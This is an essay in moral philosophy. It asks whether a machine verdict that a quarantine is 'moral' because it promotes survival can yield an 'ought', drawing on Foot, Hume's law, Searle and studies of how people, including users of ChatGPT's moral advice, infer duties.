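After Foot gave up comparing morality with etiquette, she developed a subtler way of finding standards in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) sets out the theory from her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). To see something as a living thing, we have to see it as a member of a kind with its own way of living, and this lets us say when things have gone wrong for it. A fern's growth can go wrong, through blight for example, but a trash heap's can't. A blue tit without the blue patch on its head is unusual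 but not defective, because it can do everything a blue tit needs to do. Foot thought human vices were natural defects too, because human beings live by acting on reasons, and an unjust or uncharitable person responds to reasons badly.

Such a theory would suit the maker of an evaluator well. "This fern is blighted" is both a fact about the fern and an evaluation of it, and people can't opt out of being human. Foot also had an answer for someone who asks why he should care about being a good human being. She used to think that reasons for action came from desires and interests. Warren Quinn persuaded her that on such a theory a person with cruel desires is rationally required to satisfy them effectively, which would make rationality an odd thing to admire. She came to think that good reasoning depends on what is good for human beings, so someone who sees no reason to be just is already reasoning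 badly.

But the maker can't use the theory to defend *survival*, because Foot denied that survival and reproduction were the standard for human choices. Being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, she wrote, but choosing not to have them isn't a defective choice, "because human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Justice may even require people to lay down their lives. Her main example is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose death over service in the Nazi SS and wrote to his family that he would rather die than stain his conscience. Foot was surer that he had chosen rationally than she was of any theory of rationality, and she would reject a theory that cast doubt on his choice.

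Foot's critics doubt that biology supports even this much. William FitzPatrick argues that we can't tell a trait's real function from its lucky side effects without looking at why natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is pumping rather than making a noise, because pumping helped ancestors with hearts to reproduce. On this account, the functions of living things ultimately serve the spread of genes, and only sometimes flourishing. Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, replies that judgments about how a kind of creature lives are compatible with evolution and that an evolutionary account can't replace them. The dispute is over whether the natural standard is spreading genes, as FitzPatrick's argument implies, or living well as a human being, as Lott's does. It matters a great deal to Foot's theory but hardly at all to the outbreak evaluator.

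### Staying alive in order to do anything else

A simpler argument, which doesn't rely on biology, is that people have to be alive to pursue whatever they want, whether freedom, family or a job abroad. Reid, the councillor who wants nobody kept from a dying relative, has to be alive to visit anyone herself. It seems to follow that anyone with any goal must also want to survive.

This view has some merit. In 1959 Foot made a similar argument that everyone has reason to avoid injury, because people need their limbs for almost anything they might want to do. But she allowed that someone can have a stronger reason to accept an injury, and the same is true of death. People can't do much without sleep either, yet parents sit up all night with a sick child. If survival matters because of the things it makes possible, those things can sometimes outweigh it.

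Some goals don't require the person who has them to stay alive, and a few require that person to die. The Polish priest Maximilian Kolbe volunteered to die in place of a fellow prisoner at Auschwitz, and he achieved his goal by dying. In other cases, surviving doesn't make any other goal possible. Foot argued in an essay on euthanasia that continued existence isn't good in itself, even without suffering, and that to be good, a life must contain a minimum of ordinary human goods, such as the support of a family or community, enough food to more or less satisfy one's hunger, and rest at night.

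The argument also proves less than the maker needs, because it is only about each person's own survival. Hale has to be alive to start his new job, but he doesn't need 30 strangers to be alive. The argument therefore gives him a strong reason to leave town before Friday but no reason to vote for the quarantine.

### Agreement that extinction is bad

Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, though some people believe we should stop having children altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions them because it is hard to see how evolution could have produced that belief by distorting their reasoning. But even if everyone agreed that humanity should survive, that would be a fact about opinion, like the fact that nearly everyone thinks genocide is wrong. Both beliefs may well be true, but the number of people who hold them doesn't make them true.

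A defender could answer that the agreement is evidence, because when almost everyone who thinks about a question gives the same answer, the answer is often right. But natural selection would have produced creatures who valued survival whether or not survival was objectively valuable. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution rewarded whatever moral beliefs led our ancestors to out-reproduce their peers, so it would be a coincidence if those beliefs matched moral truths that don't depend on what anyone values. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) discusses arguments of this kind, which challenge values by citing their evolutionary origins. A defender who cites those origins in support of valuing survival, as Spencer's followers did, can't comfortably present people's agreement as independent confirmation.

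Street's argument isn't decisive. People have worked out quantum field theory with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, and perhaps they have discovered moral truths in the same way, by reflection. If so, the case for survival as a goal depends on how good that reflection is, and the goal's evolutionary origin adds nothing to the case.

Agreement that humanity should survive doesn't settle much. An outbreak that kills 60 people in a town of 1,000 doesn't threaten the species, so councillors who all want humanity to survive can still disagree about a quarantine.

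### The surgeon, and three ways to repair the criterion

The criterion has a problem even for people who care about survival above everything else. Suppose a surgeon kills a patient who came in for a check-up and uses his organs to save five others who would die without transplants. Five people live and one dies, so the evaluator returns "moral: promotes survival", even though almost everyone would call the killing murder.

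Foot used pairs of cases to show that counting lives leaves out morally important differences. In one, a driver hurrying along a beach to save one person from the tide turns aside to save five others, and the one drowns. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by running someone over. Five people are saved and one dies in each case, so the evaluator would approve of both. Foot thought only the first was permissible, because in the second the driver starts the chain of events that kills someone rather than letting one continue. She also described doctors who withhold a drug from a patient so that he will die and they can use his organs to save five others. The doctors don't start the events that kill him, but she thought they still act wrongly because they aim at his death.

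Some people would still judge by the number of lives saved. Joshua Greene has studied why most people think it wrong to shove a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from hitting five others, but permissible to divert the trolley towards one person. He thinks that hands-on violence triggers a primitive emotional reaction, and that a rational morality would judge actions by their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests testing this explanation with a case in which a lever knocks the man off the bridge. If people still object when nobody touches him, their reaction to hands-on violence can't be the whole explanation. The surgeon's defenders would then have to explain away that objection too.

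One repair is to count the survival of the group instead of the individual. This explains some self-sacrifice, since a community full of egoists is vulnerable, and Mary Midgley thought a consistently egoistic species would be "either solitary or extinct". It doesn't explain Kolbe, who exchanged one life for another and left the group the same size. It doesn't help with the surgeon either, because the group is better off if the five survive. It can also lead to ugly conclusions. Spencer opposed helping "the bad" to multiply because he thought this would burden later generations with enemies. The repaired criterion is still descriptive, once the machine's maker has said whose survival counts. But it no more explains why someone should serve the group's survival than the original criterion explained why she should serve her own.

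A second repair applies the criterion to rules. If surgeons killed patients for their organs, people would stay away from hospitals and more of them would die, so a rule against it promotes survival. This gives the right verdict on the surgeon, but for a strange reason, since what she did to the sixth patient seems wrong whatever its effect on hospital attendance. It also faces the problem Foot called the tight corner. In 1959 she had argued that people should judge justice by the value of being a just person in general, even when a particular just act badly harms them. She later gave such cases as a reason for changing her mind. If the surgeon is certain that nobody will ever find out, breaking the rule saves four more lives than keeping it, and a person who cares only about survival needs some other reason to keep it. The criterion is still descriptive, since researchers could in principle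 compare death rates under different rules, although that would be much harder than comparing 30 with 60.

The most appealing way to repair this view is to replace bare survival with flourishing. The farm boy then no longer looks irrational, the doctor has no duty to prolong a life with nothing good left in it, and a resident's last visit to her father has value. Flourishing is also harder to dismiss as a goal, because it is stranger to ask why we should care whether people's lives go well than to ask why we should care how many people are alive.

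The maker could keep this version descriptive by turning flourishing into a checklist, with points for food, rest and family support. But a resident could reasonably ask why those items were on the list and freedom wasn't. The resident could also ask whether a life that scored well was actually good, which is close to a famous question of G. E. Moore's. Or the maker could follow Foot and leave flourishing to judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she didn't think anyone could discover empirically which human choices are good, and Lott takes this to suggest that her ethics can't be reduced to any other subject. An evaluator built on her standard would have to judge how much a last visit matters in a human life before giving a verdict on the quarantine, and its maker could no longer say that it only describes.

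## Whether an "ought" follows logically from the verdict

A maker who sticks to counting deaths can still say that he only describes. But he may hope that the description logically implies an "ought", so that anyone who accepts that sealing the quarter saves 30 lives would contradict herself by denying that the council ought to seal it. David Hume gave the classic reason for doubting this in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

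Hume complained that other moral writers would reason in the ordinary way for a while, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought" in every sentence. He thought the change was easy to miss but mattered a great deal. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, a writer needs to explain "what seems altogether inconceivable", namely how he can deduce it from entirely different relations.

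Philosophers now use the name "Hume's law" for the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion. The claim is controversial. Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* lists Hare among its defenders and Foot (1958) among those who rejected some form of it.

### The missing premise

Without a bridge premise, the outbreak argument is short:

- Sealing the quarter promotes survival.
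- So the council ought to seal the quarter.

An argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Even a person who cares only about survival can see that this one is invalid. If the council had enough staff for either the sealing or the more effective vaccination campaign, but not both, she would say it ought to vaccinate instead.

A bridge premise makes the argument valid:

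- Sealing the quarter promotes survival.
- The council ought to do whatever promotes survival.
- So the council ought to seal the quarter.

This has the same form as "This is a fern, all ferns are plants, so this is a plant". But the second line is normative, and the evaluator didn't supply it. It also can't be right as stated. Sealing and vaccinating both promote survival compared with doing nothing, so it implies that the council ought to do both, which it can't. "The council ought to do whatever leaves the most people alive" avoids that problem, but then the first line has to compare sealing with every other plan. The new premise would also oblige the council to approve of the surgeon who kills one patient to save five. A bridge premise can easily make the argument valid, but it is hard to find one that is true.

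People seldom state such premises. A councillor who hears that 30 more people will die may go straight to "then we ought to seal it". In *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There and What Kind Ought There Be?* (2017), Magnus and Mandle argue that we can describe our reasoning in a way that either forbids or allows this step. They conclude that whether there is a gap is a practical question, with different answers for different purposes. The town has a strong practical reason to state the premise. Reid, who wants nobody kept from a dying relative, can challenge a stated premise at the meeting more easily than a habit of inference that her colleagues don't notice.

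### Tea-drinking in England

Arthur Prior, a philosopher from New Zealand, defended Hume's law when he was young. In 1960 he changed his mind and published several arguments that seem to refute it. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's book of that name, presents Prior's case as a dilemma. It begins with a fact:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

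This is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is true. Now suppose that the English have given up tea:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is valid too, because if at least one of two claims is true and the first is false, the second must be true. Hume's law, as people usually state it, is therefore false whether or not the "either … or" sentence is normative. If it is, the first argument draws a normative conclusion from a plain fact. If it isn't, the second argument draws a normative conclusion from two premises that aren't normative.

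It is tempting to dismiss this as a trick, but another of Prior's examples is closer to what evaluators do. In the simplified form that Pigden gives in *On the Triviality of Hume’s Law*, undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. The outbreak verdict allows a similar inference:

- Sealing the quarter promotes survival.
- So if the council ought to do whatever promotes survival, it ought to seal the quarter.

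The argument needs no bridge premise because the conclusion now contains the bridge, after the "if". A conditional moral claim therefore follows from the evaluator's fact alone. An adequate repair of Hume's law has to explain why the maker gains so little from this.

### Schurz's repair

Gerhard Schurz, an Austrian philosopher, based his repair on the fact that Prior's examples work equally well with the opposite "ought". From the popularity of tea in England, it also follows that either tea-drinking is common there or every New Zealander ought *not* to be shot. Roughly, Schurz showed that facts alone never yield an "ought" that favours doing something over doing the opposite.

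If a conclusion containing "ought" follows from premises that don't contain it, we can replace any predicate within the scope of the "ought" with any other predicate of the same grammatical type throughout, and the argument will still be valid. Schurz proved this in 1997 for a wide range of deontic logics, which are logics of obligation and permission.

His theorem applies to the outbreak argument. If "the council ought to seal the quarter" followed from the fact that sealing promotes survival, then "the council ought not to seal the quarter" would follow from the same fact. Both can't follow in any logic that rules out contradictory duties, so the argument is invalid without its bridge premise. The fact does entail that if the council ought to do whatever promotes survival, it ought to seal the quarter, but it also entails that if the council ought to *prevent* whatever promotes survival,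 it ought to prevent the sealing.

The theorem doesn't cover logics with built-in principles linking facts to obligations, such as "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this principle seems to break Hume's law. If the town has nobody to guard the barriers, the council can't seal the quarter, so it isn't true that the council ought to. Schurz showed that adding this principle, along with the principle that whatever is necessary ought to be so, makes little practical difference. Pigden explains that if facts then imply that something ought to happen, they also imply that it does happen. Facts could imply that the council has no duty to seal the quarter, but not that it has a duty it might fail to carry out.

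*Is, Ought, and Cut* (Gratzl and Pavlović 2023) reaches a related result by a different method. In a range of deontic logics, no purely normative conclusion follows non-trivially from purely descriptive premises. "The council ought to seal the quarter" is purely normative in this sense, unlike Prior's mixed sentences.

### Russell's repair

Schurz has to start with a list of normative words, which is awkward here because people disagree about whether the evaluator's "moral" belongs on it. Gillian Russell's repair doesn't need a list. On her account, a sentence is normative if changing the standards of right and wrong, with every other fact left alone, can turn it from true to false. If those standards were different, tea-drinking would be just as common in England, but it might no longer be true that New Zealanders ought to live.

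Russell makes this precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and labels some of them "superb". "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* holds in every superb world, and changing the standards means labeling a different set of worlds superb. She proves that a normative conclusion never follows from premises that are jointly non-normative, unless the truth of the premises guarantees that the conclusion stays true whichever worlds are labeled superb.

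Two worlds are enough to show that the outbreak argument is invalid. The council seals the quarter in one and leaves it open in the other, but in both, sealing would save 30 lives. If only the first world is superb, the council ought to seal the quarter. If only the second is superb, the premise that sealing would save 30 lives is still true, but the conclusion that the council ought to seal the quarter is false. Adding the bridge premise makes the premises jointly normative, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect the argument to be invalid.

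Both halves of Prior's dilemma lose their force. The "unless" clause covers the first tea argument, because as long as tea-drinking is common, the "either … or" sentence is true whatever the standards are. It also covers the conditional about the council and the inference from "can't" to "not obliged". The premises of the second tea argument are jointly normative, since they can both be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot. Brown's *Two Versions of Hume's Law* also considers a version of the law that applies to premises taken together rather than one by one.

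A maker could still say that the link between survival and "ought" is part of logic. He would allow a choice of superb worlds only if the council does whatever promotes survival in all of them. The outbreak argument is then valid in his logic, as another of the exceptions that Russell's theorem allows. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume’s Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, made a similar complaint about two earlier proofs, one of which Russell wrote with Greg Restall. They argue that we need ethics to help decide which truths about "ought" to build into a logic. So we can accuse the maker of hiding his bridge premise in the logic, but we need a moral argument to show that the premise is false.

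Hume's law also proves less about morality than people often suppose. Pigden notes that nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, and this doesn't make hedgehogs any less real. Magnus and Mandle draw a parallel with the problem of induction. The evaluator's forecast of 30 deaths doesn't follow logically from records of past outbreaks, since the future could be different, but the council can still reasonably rely on a good forecast. Likewise, 30 lives may be an excellent reason to seal the quarter without entailing that the council ought to.

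### Searle and the five dollars

An argument that isn't valid by logic alone can become valid when a definition is added. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" has the same logical form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers", which is invalid. The first becomes valid once we add that bachelors have no wives, which is true by definition. Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* that Hume himself accepted a definition linking facts to morality, on which a virtue is any quality that a suitable spectator finds pleasing in a certain way. A maker could therefore accept Hume's law and still look for a definition that links the machine's verdicts to an "ought".

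Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, made the best-known attempt of this kind:

1. Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has made Smith a promise.
3. By promising, he has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. So he has that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

The second line follows if the conditions were right, for example if Jones was speaking seriously, understood English and wasn't acting in a play. The third follows because promising, by definition, means placing oneself under an obligation. The last two follow if other things are equal. According to Searle, the extra premises are all empirical facts, tautologies or descriptions of how people use words.

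Judith and James Thomson objected that "other things are equal" is a moral premise, because it means that nothing cancels or outweighs the promise. Searle replied by moving the phrase into the conclusion, so that it reads "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay." Pigden agrees that such a qualified conclusion can still be a substantive moral claim, so the objection doesn't defeat the general strategy.

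The more serious objection is that the derivation depends on accepting an institution. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, argues that the "ought" enters when a speaker uses the word "promise" without reservation, because she then commits herself to the practice of promising. He compares "promise" with words like "infidel". Someone may meet all the factual conditions for being an infidel, but most of us would use the word only to report what others call him. Similarly, we could report that Jones did what people who accept promising call "promising".

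Searle imagined an anthropologist who talks in this way, but he thought her case was irrelevant because his own argument uses the words literally. He also compared asking whether people ought to keep their promises to asking whether triangles have three sides. He thought the question about promises only seems real because we confuse it with the question of whether to have promising at all.

Pigden has a good diagnosis of Searle's derivation of an "ought" from a promise, which he credits to Hare. When Magnus Carlsen puts Viswanathan Anand in check, it follows that Anand ought to get out of check, but only by the rules of chess. Similarly, when Jones promises to pay, it follows that he ought to pay by the rules of promising. Dropping "by the rules" requires the premise that people ought to follow those rules, which is a moral claim, though a very plausible one. Searle's "ought" is relative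 to a standard, and Hume's law was never meant to exclude that kind of "ought".

Searle's later work makes his position harder to defend. Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, points out that Searle came to think all institutional facts involve rights or obligations, and that making a promise, or even saying an English sentence, is an institutional fact. On that theory, the derivation starts from evaluative premises.

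The town could create an institution like promising for its evaluator. If the council had voted in the spring to carry out any plan the evaluator called "moral", then by its own rules the council ought to seal the quarter. But that "ought" would come from the vote, and the same rules would bind the council equally if the evaluator called plans "moral" for serving the mayor's revenge.

### Defining "moral" as "promotes survival"

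A definition of "moral" might seem to offer a shorter route:

1. Sealing the quarter promotes survival.
2. "Moral" means "promotes survival".
3. So sealing the quarter is moral.
4. The council ought to do what is moral.
5. So the council ought to seal the quarter.

The first three lines are fine. Given the definition, the verdict is true if the arithmetic is right. The fourth line is close to a truism if "moral" has its ordinary sense of "morally required", but then the word has changed its meaning since the third line and the argument fails. If "moral" keeps the maker's sense, the fourth line restates the bridge premise. The maker could also define "ought" as "promotes survival", but the conclusion would then repeat the first line, and the councillors would still have to decide what to do.

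The maker may think that "moral" already means "promotes survival" in English, rather than stipulating that meaning. The philosopher G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) applies to all such definitions. Moore was writing about the word "good", and Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* describes his view that defining it in terms of anything else is a fallacy. Anyone who wonders whether an unmarried man is a bachelor hasn't understood the words, but someone who knows that an action promotes survival can still sensibly ask whether it is moral, so the question is open. In the surgeon's case, most people would answer that it isn't.

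This open question argument is convincing against the survival definition. It is less convincing as a proof that no definition could succeed, because a correct definition need not be obvious. People use "ought" fluently without being able to define it. If Finlay is right that every "ought" is about the means to some end, his definition is correct even though many competent speakers doubt it.

### Water and Moral Twin Earth

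Naturalists, who hold that moral facts are natural facts, can accept Moore's point about meaning. Water is H2O even though "water" doesn't mean "H2O". People used the word for centuries while it was still an open question what water is made of, until chemists discovered the answer. Pigden argues that goodness might likewise be a natural property even if "good" isn't synonymous with any description of that property. The maker could therefore present "being moral is promoting survival" as a discovery.

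He would then need to explain how "moral" came to refer to promoting survival without anyone realising it. Hilary Putnam gave such an explanation for "water" by imagining Twin Earth, a planet where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes and falls as rain. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H2O. If a visitor from Earth says "This isn't water" and a local says "Yes, it is", they aren't disagreeing, because they are using the same word for different liquids. Richard Boyd and other naturalists proposed that moral words also refer to whatever properties actually regulate people's use of them.

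In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "moral" as we do, to praise, blame and decide how to act, but a different property regulates their use of the word. Suppose that survival regulates our use and consent regulates theirs. We say that sealing the quarter is moral, and they say it isn't, because the residents haven't agreed to it. If "moral" worked like "water", the two groups would mean different things by the word and wouldn't be disagreeing. But they seem to disagree, as Hare's two societies seemed to disagree about wealth. Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words don't refer in the way that "water" does.

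The reply relies on our reaction to an imaginary case, and naturalists can explain that reaction differently. Two groups can disagree about whether to seal off a quarter even if they mean different things by "moral". Naturalists can also adopt another theory of how moral words refer.

A more basic problem is that the maker lacks evidence for the proposed identity. Chemists could support the claim that water is H2O by splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. The nearest equivalent in ethics is to check the identity against our firmest judgments about cases, and the survival criterion fits poorly with our judgments about the surgeon and Kolbe's sacrifice at Auschwitz. Even if the identity were true, it wouldn't be a truth of logic, so the maker would have to add it as a premise. Pigden makes a similar point about the common view that two situations can't differ morally without also differing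 in some non-moral way. The facts of the outbreak may settle what the council ought to do, but a list of those facts doesn't logically entail it.

### What logic settles for each reading

If the maker has only stipulated a meaning for "moral", the verdict just restates the survival claim. No change in moral standards could make it false, so it is descriptive by Russell's test. The only "oughts" that follow from it are vacuous ones like Prior's.

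If the verdict reports the town's code, it can entail that *by the code* the council ought to seal the quarter. The council can't drop "by the code" without the further premise that it ought to do what the code requires, and someone who accepts the verdict can reject that premise.

A verdict about the means to a goal supports a conditional, such as "If the council ought to do whatever promotes survival, it ought to take this measure." An unconditional "ought" follows once the council accepts the "if" clause. It doesn't follow if the clause says only that the council wants people to survive, just as a murderer's wanting his rival dead doesn't make it true that he ought to use poison.

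A substantive moral verdict is already normative, so drawing a normative conclusion from it doesn't break Hume's law. If "moral" means "required", it follows that the council ought to seal the quarter, but if it means "permitted", it follows only that the council may. However, the program reached its verdict by comparing 30 with 60, and that comparison alone doesn't entail a substantive moral verdict. To derive one from his figures, the maker needs a moral premise.

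## What people infer when they are given a descriptive verdict

Most people infer what they should do without being given such a premise. A traveller who hears that a pill will protect her from malaria concludes that she should take it. Psychologists call this inference deontic introduction, because it introduces a deontic word (a word of duty or permission, such as "should") that the premises don't contain. People make this inference whether or not it is logically valid, and the councillors may well make it when they read the outbreak verdict.

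### From a dog bite to a "should"

*Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought* (Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) breaks the inference into four steps. The inference starts from a statement that an action will have a good or bad result, such as "If you pull the dog's tail, then it will bite you" (an example from Wilkinson, Elqayam and colleagues, 2017, *Counterfactual Conditionals and Normative Rules*). The listener judges that being bitten is bad and that pulling the tail causes the bite. She then judges that pulling the tail is bad because the bite is bad, and concludes that she shouldn't do it, though she may be aware only of this conclusion.

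A councillor who read only "sealing the quarter promotes survival" could reason in the same way that survival is good and sealing the quarter brings it about, so sealing is good, and therefore the council should do it. If the verdict also called sealing "moral", she would not have to infer that it is good. But if the model is right, she could reach the "should" without that word. A maker who deleted "moral" to avoid prescribing might therefore find that the council still drew the same conclusion.

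None of this refutes Hume's law, because the listener starts by adding her own value judgment. Elqayam and colleagues describe the premises as descriptive "although value-laden" and class the inference among those with unstated premises. The LessWrong writer who left a premise for his readers to supply was relying on them to reason this way.

The same group had tested the model in five experiments, published in 2015. Participants read a short story about someone facing a choice, followed by a sentence such as "If Lisa buys the booklet, she will pass the exam". They rated how strongly various conclusions followed, for example that Lisa must, should or may buy the booklet, or that she must not, should not or need not. They favoured different conclusions depending on whether the result was good or bad, and how strongly they favoured them depended on the strength of the causal link between the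 action and the result.

Extra information could also undo the inference. In one story, Sue is packing for a safari and worried about malaria. Participants tended to infer that she should take malaria pills, but not once they learned that the pills contained only sugar. Adding a premise can't make a valid argument invalid, so "Sue should take the pills" was at most a reasonable presumption.

Wilkinson and colleagues measured how strong the presumption is. They kept 62 participants, who read five stories. In one, Martin cooks pasta for his new girlfriend with cheap oil, it turns out greasy, and he says it would have tasted better with a special olive oil from Fontignani. Participants rated conclusions from 1 ("definitely does not follow") to 7 ("definitely follows"). Across the stories, conclusions with "should" averaged 5.55, those with "may" 5.37, and those with "must" 4.31, barely above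 the middle of the scale. Other participants also read an objection to the action, such as that producing Martin's oil harms the environment. Their ratings averaged 3.80 for "should" and 2.96 for "must", while "may" was only slightly lower than without the objection, at 4.93.

Participants seem to have been judging what Martin should do, all things considered. On Finlay's theory, the natural reading of their judgment would be narrower: "for the sake of tasty pasta, Martin should use the better oil". But their agreement fell by nearly two points when they read that the Fontignani oil harms the environment, even though it would make the pasta just as tasty. They may have switched to a different goal when they read about the damage, but that seems less likely. If the councillors also read the outbreak verdict as an all-things-considered judgment, they will take it as more than a claim about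 means.

### Scurvy, shellfish and beef liver

Two experiments published by Elqayam and colleagues in 2017 used harder cases, in which a good result conflicts with a duty. In one, an anthropologist called Ben finds that members of a religious sect have scurvy because their beliefs severely limit their intake of fruit and vegetables. Participants read that if Ben got the members to eat more of these, he would save them from the deficiency. They rated whether it followed that Ben must, should or may get them to eat more, and whether doing so would be morally right. They gave the same two kinds of rating for the alternative, respecting the sect's beliefs.

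The first experiment had 95 participants, recruited online. Some also read that the sect's members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables, and some read that Ben's professional code required him to respect his informants' beliefs. Each addition weakened the inference that Ben should change the sect's diet, but neither made much difference to what participants thought about respecting its beliefs.

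Elqayam and colleagues report the size of these effects as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that an effect accounts for after removing the other effects. For inferences, it was 0.153 when the addition was a bad result, like the allergy, and 0.101 when it was a conflicting rule. For ratings of moral rightness, the figures were 0.101 and 0.040, and the 0.040 effect narrowly missed statistical significance. These numbers measure how differently the additions affected the two courses of action, not the proportion of people who inferred an "ought".

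In the second experiment, with 188 participants, the researchers varied how well the action would work. One group read that eating fruit and vegetables was the only cure and worked quickly. Another read that a shellfish in the sect's diet stopped the body from absorbing vitamin C, so the fruit wouldn't help. A third read that beef liver would cure the scurvy too, without offending anyone's beliefs. Weakening the causal link in these ways reduced both the inferences (0.062) and the ratings of moral rightness (0.047). The shellfish clearly lowered ratings of "must", but the beef liver's effect was less reliable.

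That last result is a problem for the council, because a vaccination campaign plays the same role in the town's case that beef liver played in the study. Learning that another plan would work as well should make the councillors much less sure that they must seal the quarter, but people don't seem to adjust reliably for this. The evaluator doesn't mention vaccination, so the councillors could adjust only if somebody else brought it up.

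People who start from a duty may react differently. Judgments about respecting the sect's beliefs mostly did not change when the consequences of changing its diet got worse, though the professional code did affect them in the second experiment. Reid, the councillor who thinks nobody should be kept from a dying relative, might therefore accept every figure on the screen without becoming more inclined to conclude "we should seal it". Elqayam and colleagues add that their observation is psychological, and that drawing an ethical conclusion from it would itself be a leap from "is" to "ought".

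### What the writer seems to want

A conditional can also suggest what its writer wants. *Persuading and dissuading by conditional argument* (Thompson, Evans and Handley, 2005) studied pairs of sentences about the Kyoto accord, a treaty on greenhouse gases. "If the Kyoto accord is ratified, greenhouse gas emissions will be reduced" is a persuasion, because it offers a good result as a reason to ratify. A dissuasion offers a bad result, an economic downturn, as a reason not to. Forty-eight university students reasoned about such sentences from the writer's point of view and another 48 from their own.

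Readers of the dissuasion inferred that governments shouldn't ratify the treaty, because ratifying would cause a downturn and a downturn should be avoided. The dissuasion doesn't state this conclusion, but readers took it to be the writer's point, just as they took the writer of the persuasion to favour the treaty.

Yet both sentences may be true. A writer who knows that the treaty would cut emissions and damage the economy, but mentions only the economy, gives readers good reason to think he opposes it. Likewise, sealing the quarter promotes survival but separates families. If the screen shows only "promotes survival", a councillor may reasonably suspect that someone wants the quarter sealed. But the students were thinking of a human writer. People who read a machine's output might attribute the wish to the machine, its maker or nobody.

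When the students had to argue for or against a position, they mostly either disputed whether the conditional was true or debated the merits of ratifying. The councillors can likewise question the forecast of 30 deaths, or accept it and argue that the drawbacks of the sealing are too great. The word "moral" might discourage the second kind of argument by making the merits look settled, but the experiment didn't test this because the Kyoto sentences contained no such word.

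### ChatGPT and the man on the bridge

Experiments on machines have mostly tested advice. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and asked for their own judgment on one of two trolley cases, either diverting the trolley towards one person or pushing a man off a bridge.

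The advice shifted judgments in both cases, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority judgment. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot rather than "a moral advisor" made no detectable difference in the case where they could divert the trolley, and at most a small one in the bridge case. Eighty percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but only 67% thought this was true of the other participants.

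Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. They had planned this from the start, and it makes sense, since advice can't have its intended effect on someone who hasn't read it. But people who remember advice may also be the ones who took it seriously, so the effect on everybody who saw it could be smaller.

All of that advice came with arguments, which may have persuaded people on their merits. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a second experiment, from May 2023, in which the same researchers cut the arguments from some of the answers and left a single sentence of advice. They used only the bridge dilemma, and 1,269 participants passed the same check. The table shows how many thought it right to push the man.

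| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without one | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference, and neither did changing the name of the advisor. A single sentence of advice with no argument shifted people's judgments by more than 50 percentage points. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and that any advice offers an easy way out.

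The experiment also found that ChatGPT influenced participants about as much as the moral advisor did, even though they rated it as less of a moral authority. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice found it *more* plausible than other people found the same advice from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues think these participants knew that a chatbot has little moral authority, so they justified their choice afterward by crediting the advice itself.

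Participants' ratings of ChatGPT's authority only measure their opinions, so even high ratings wouldn't have shown that they were right to follow its advice. The study's design gives a better reason to doubt that they were. ChatGPT had given both pieces of advice in answer to essentially the same question, and pushing the man can't be both right and wrong. If the question has an answer, one of the two groups was moving away from it. By contrast, the people who changed their minds about Sue's malaria pills were responding to a fact that bears on whether she should take them.

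### When reasons do help

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons matter after all. The experiment adapted Solomon Asch's method for studying conformity, in which a participant hears others give the same wrong answer before giving her own. It divided 165 participants into four groups. A control group answered 18 moral dilemmas alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors who posed as participants and agreed with one another. The other two groups heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed came from an AI system. One group heard brief answers, and the other heard answers with reasons. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the "AI" gave answers that most people would reject.

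The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that didn't, and nearly as much as the six actors did. The difference between the two AI groups was large, at 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The measure of conformity is unclear, though. Venerina and colleagues describe it as closeness to answers "derived from the control group", even though they had chosen the AI's answers to oppose that group's. They may mean the reverse of the control group's answers.

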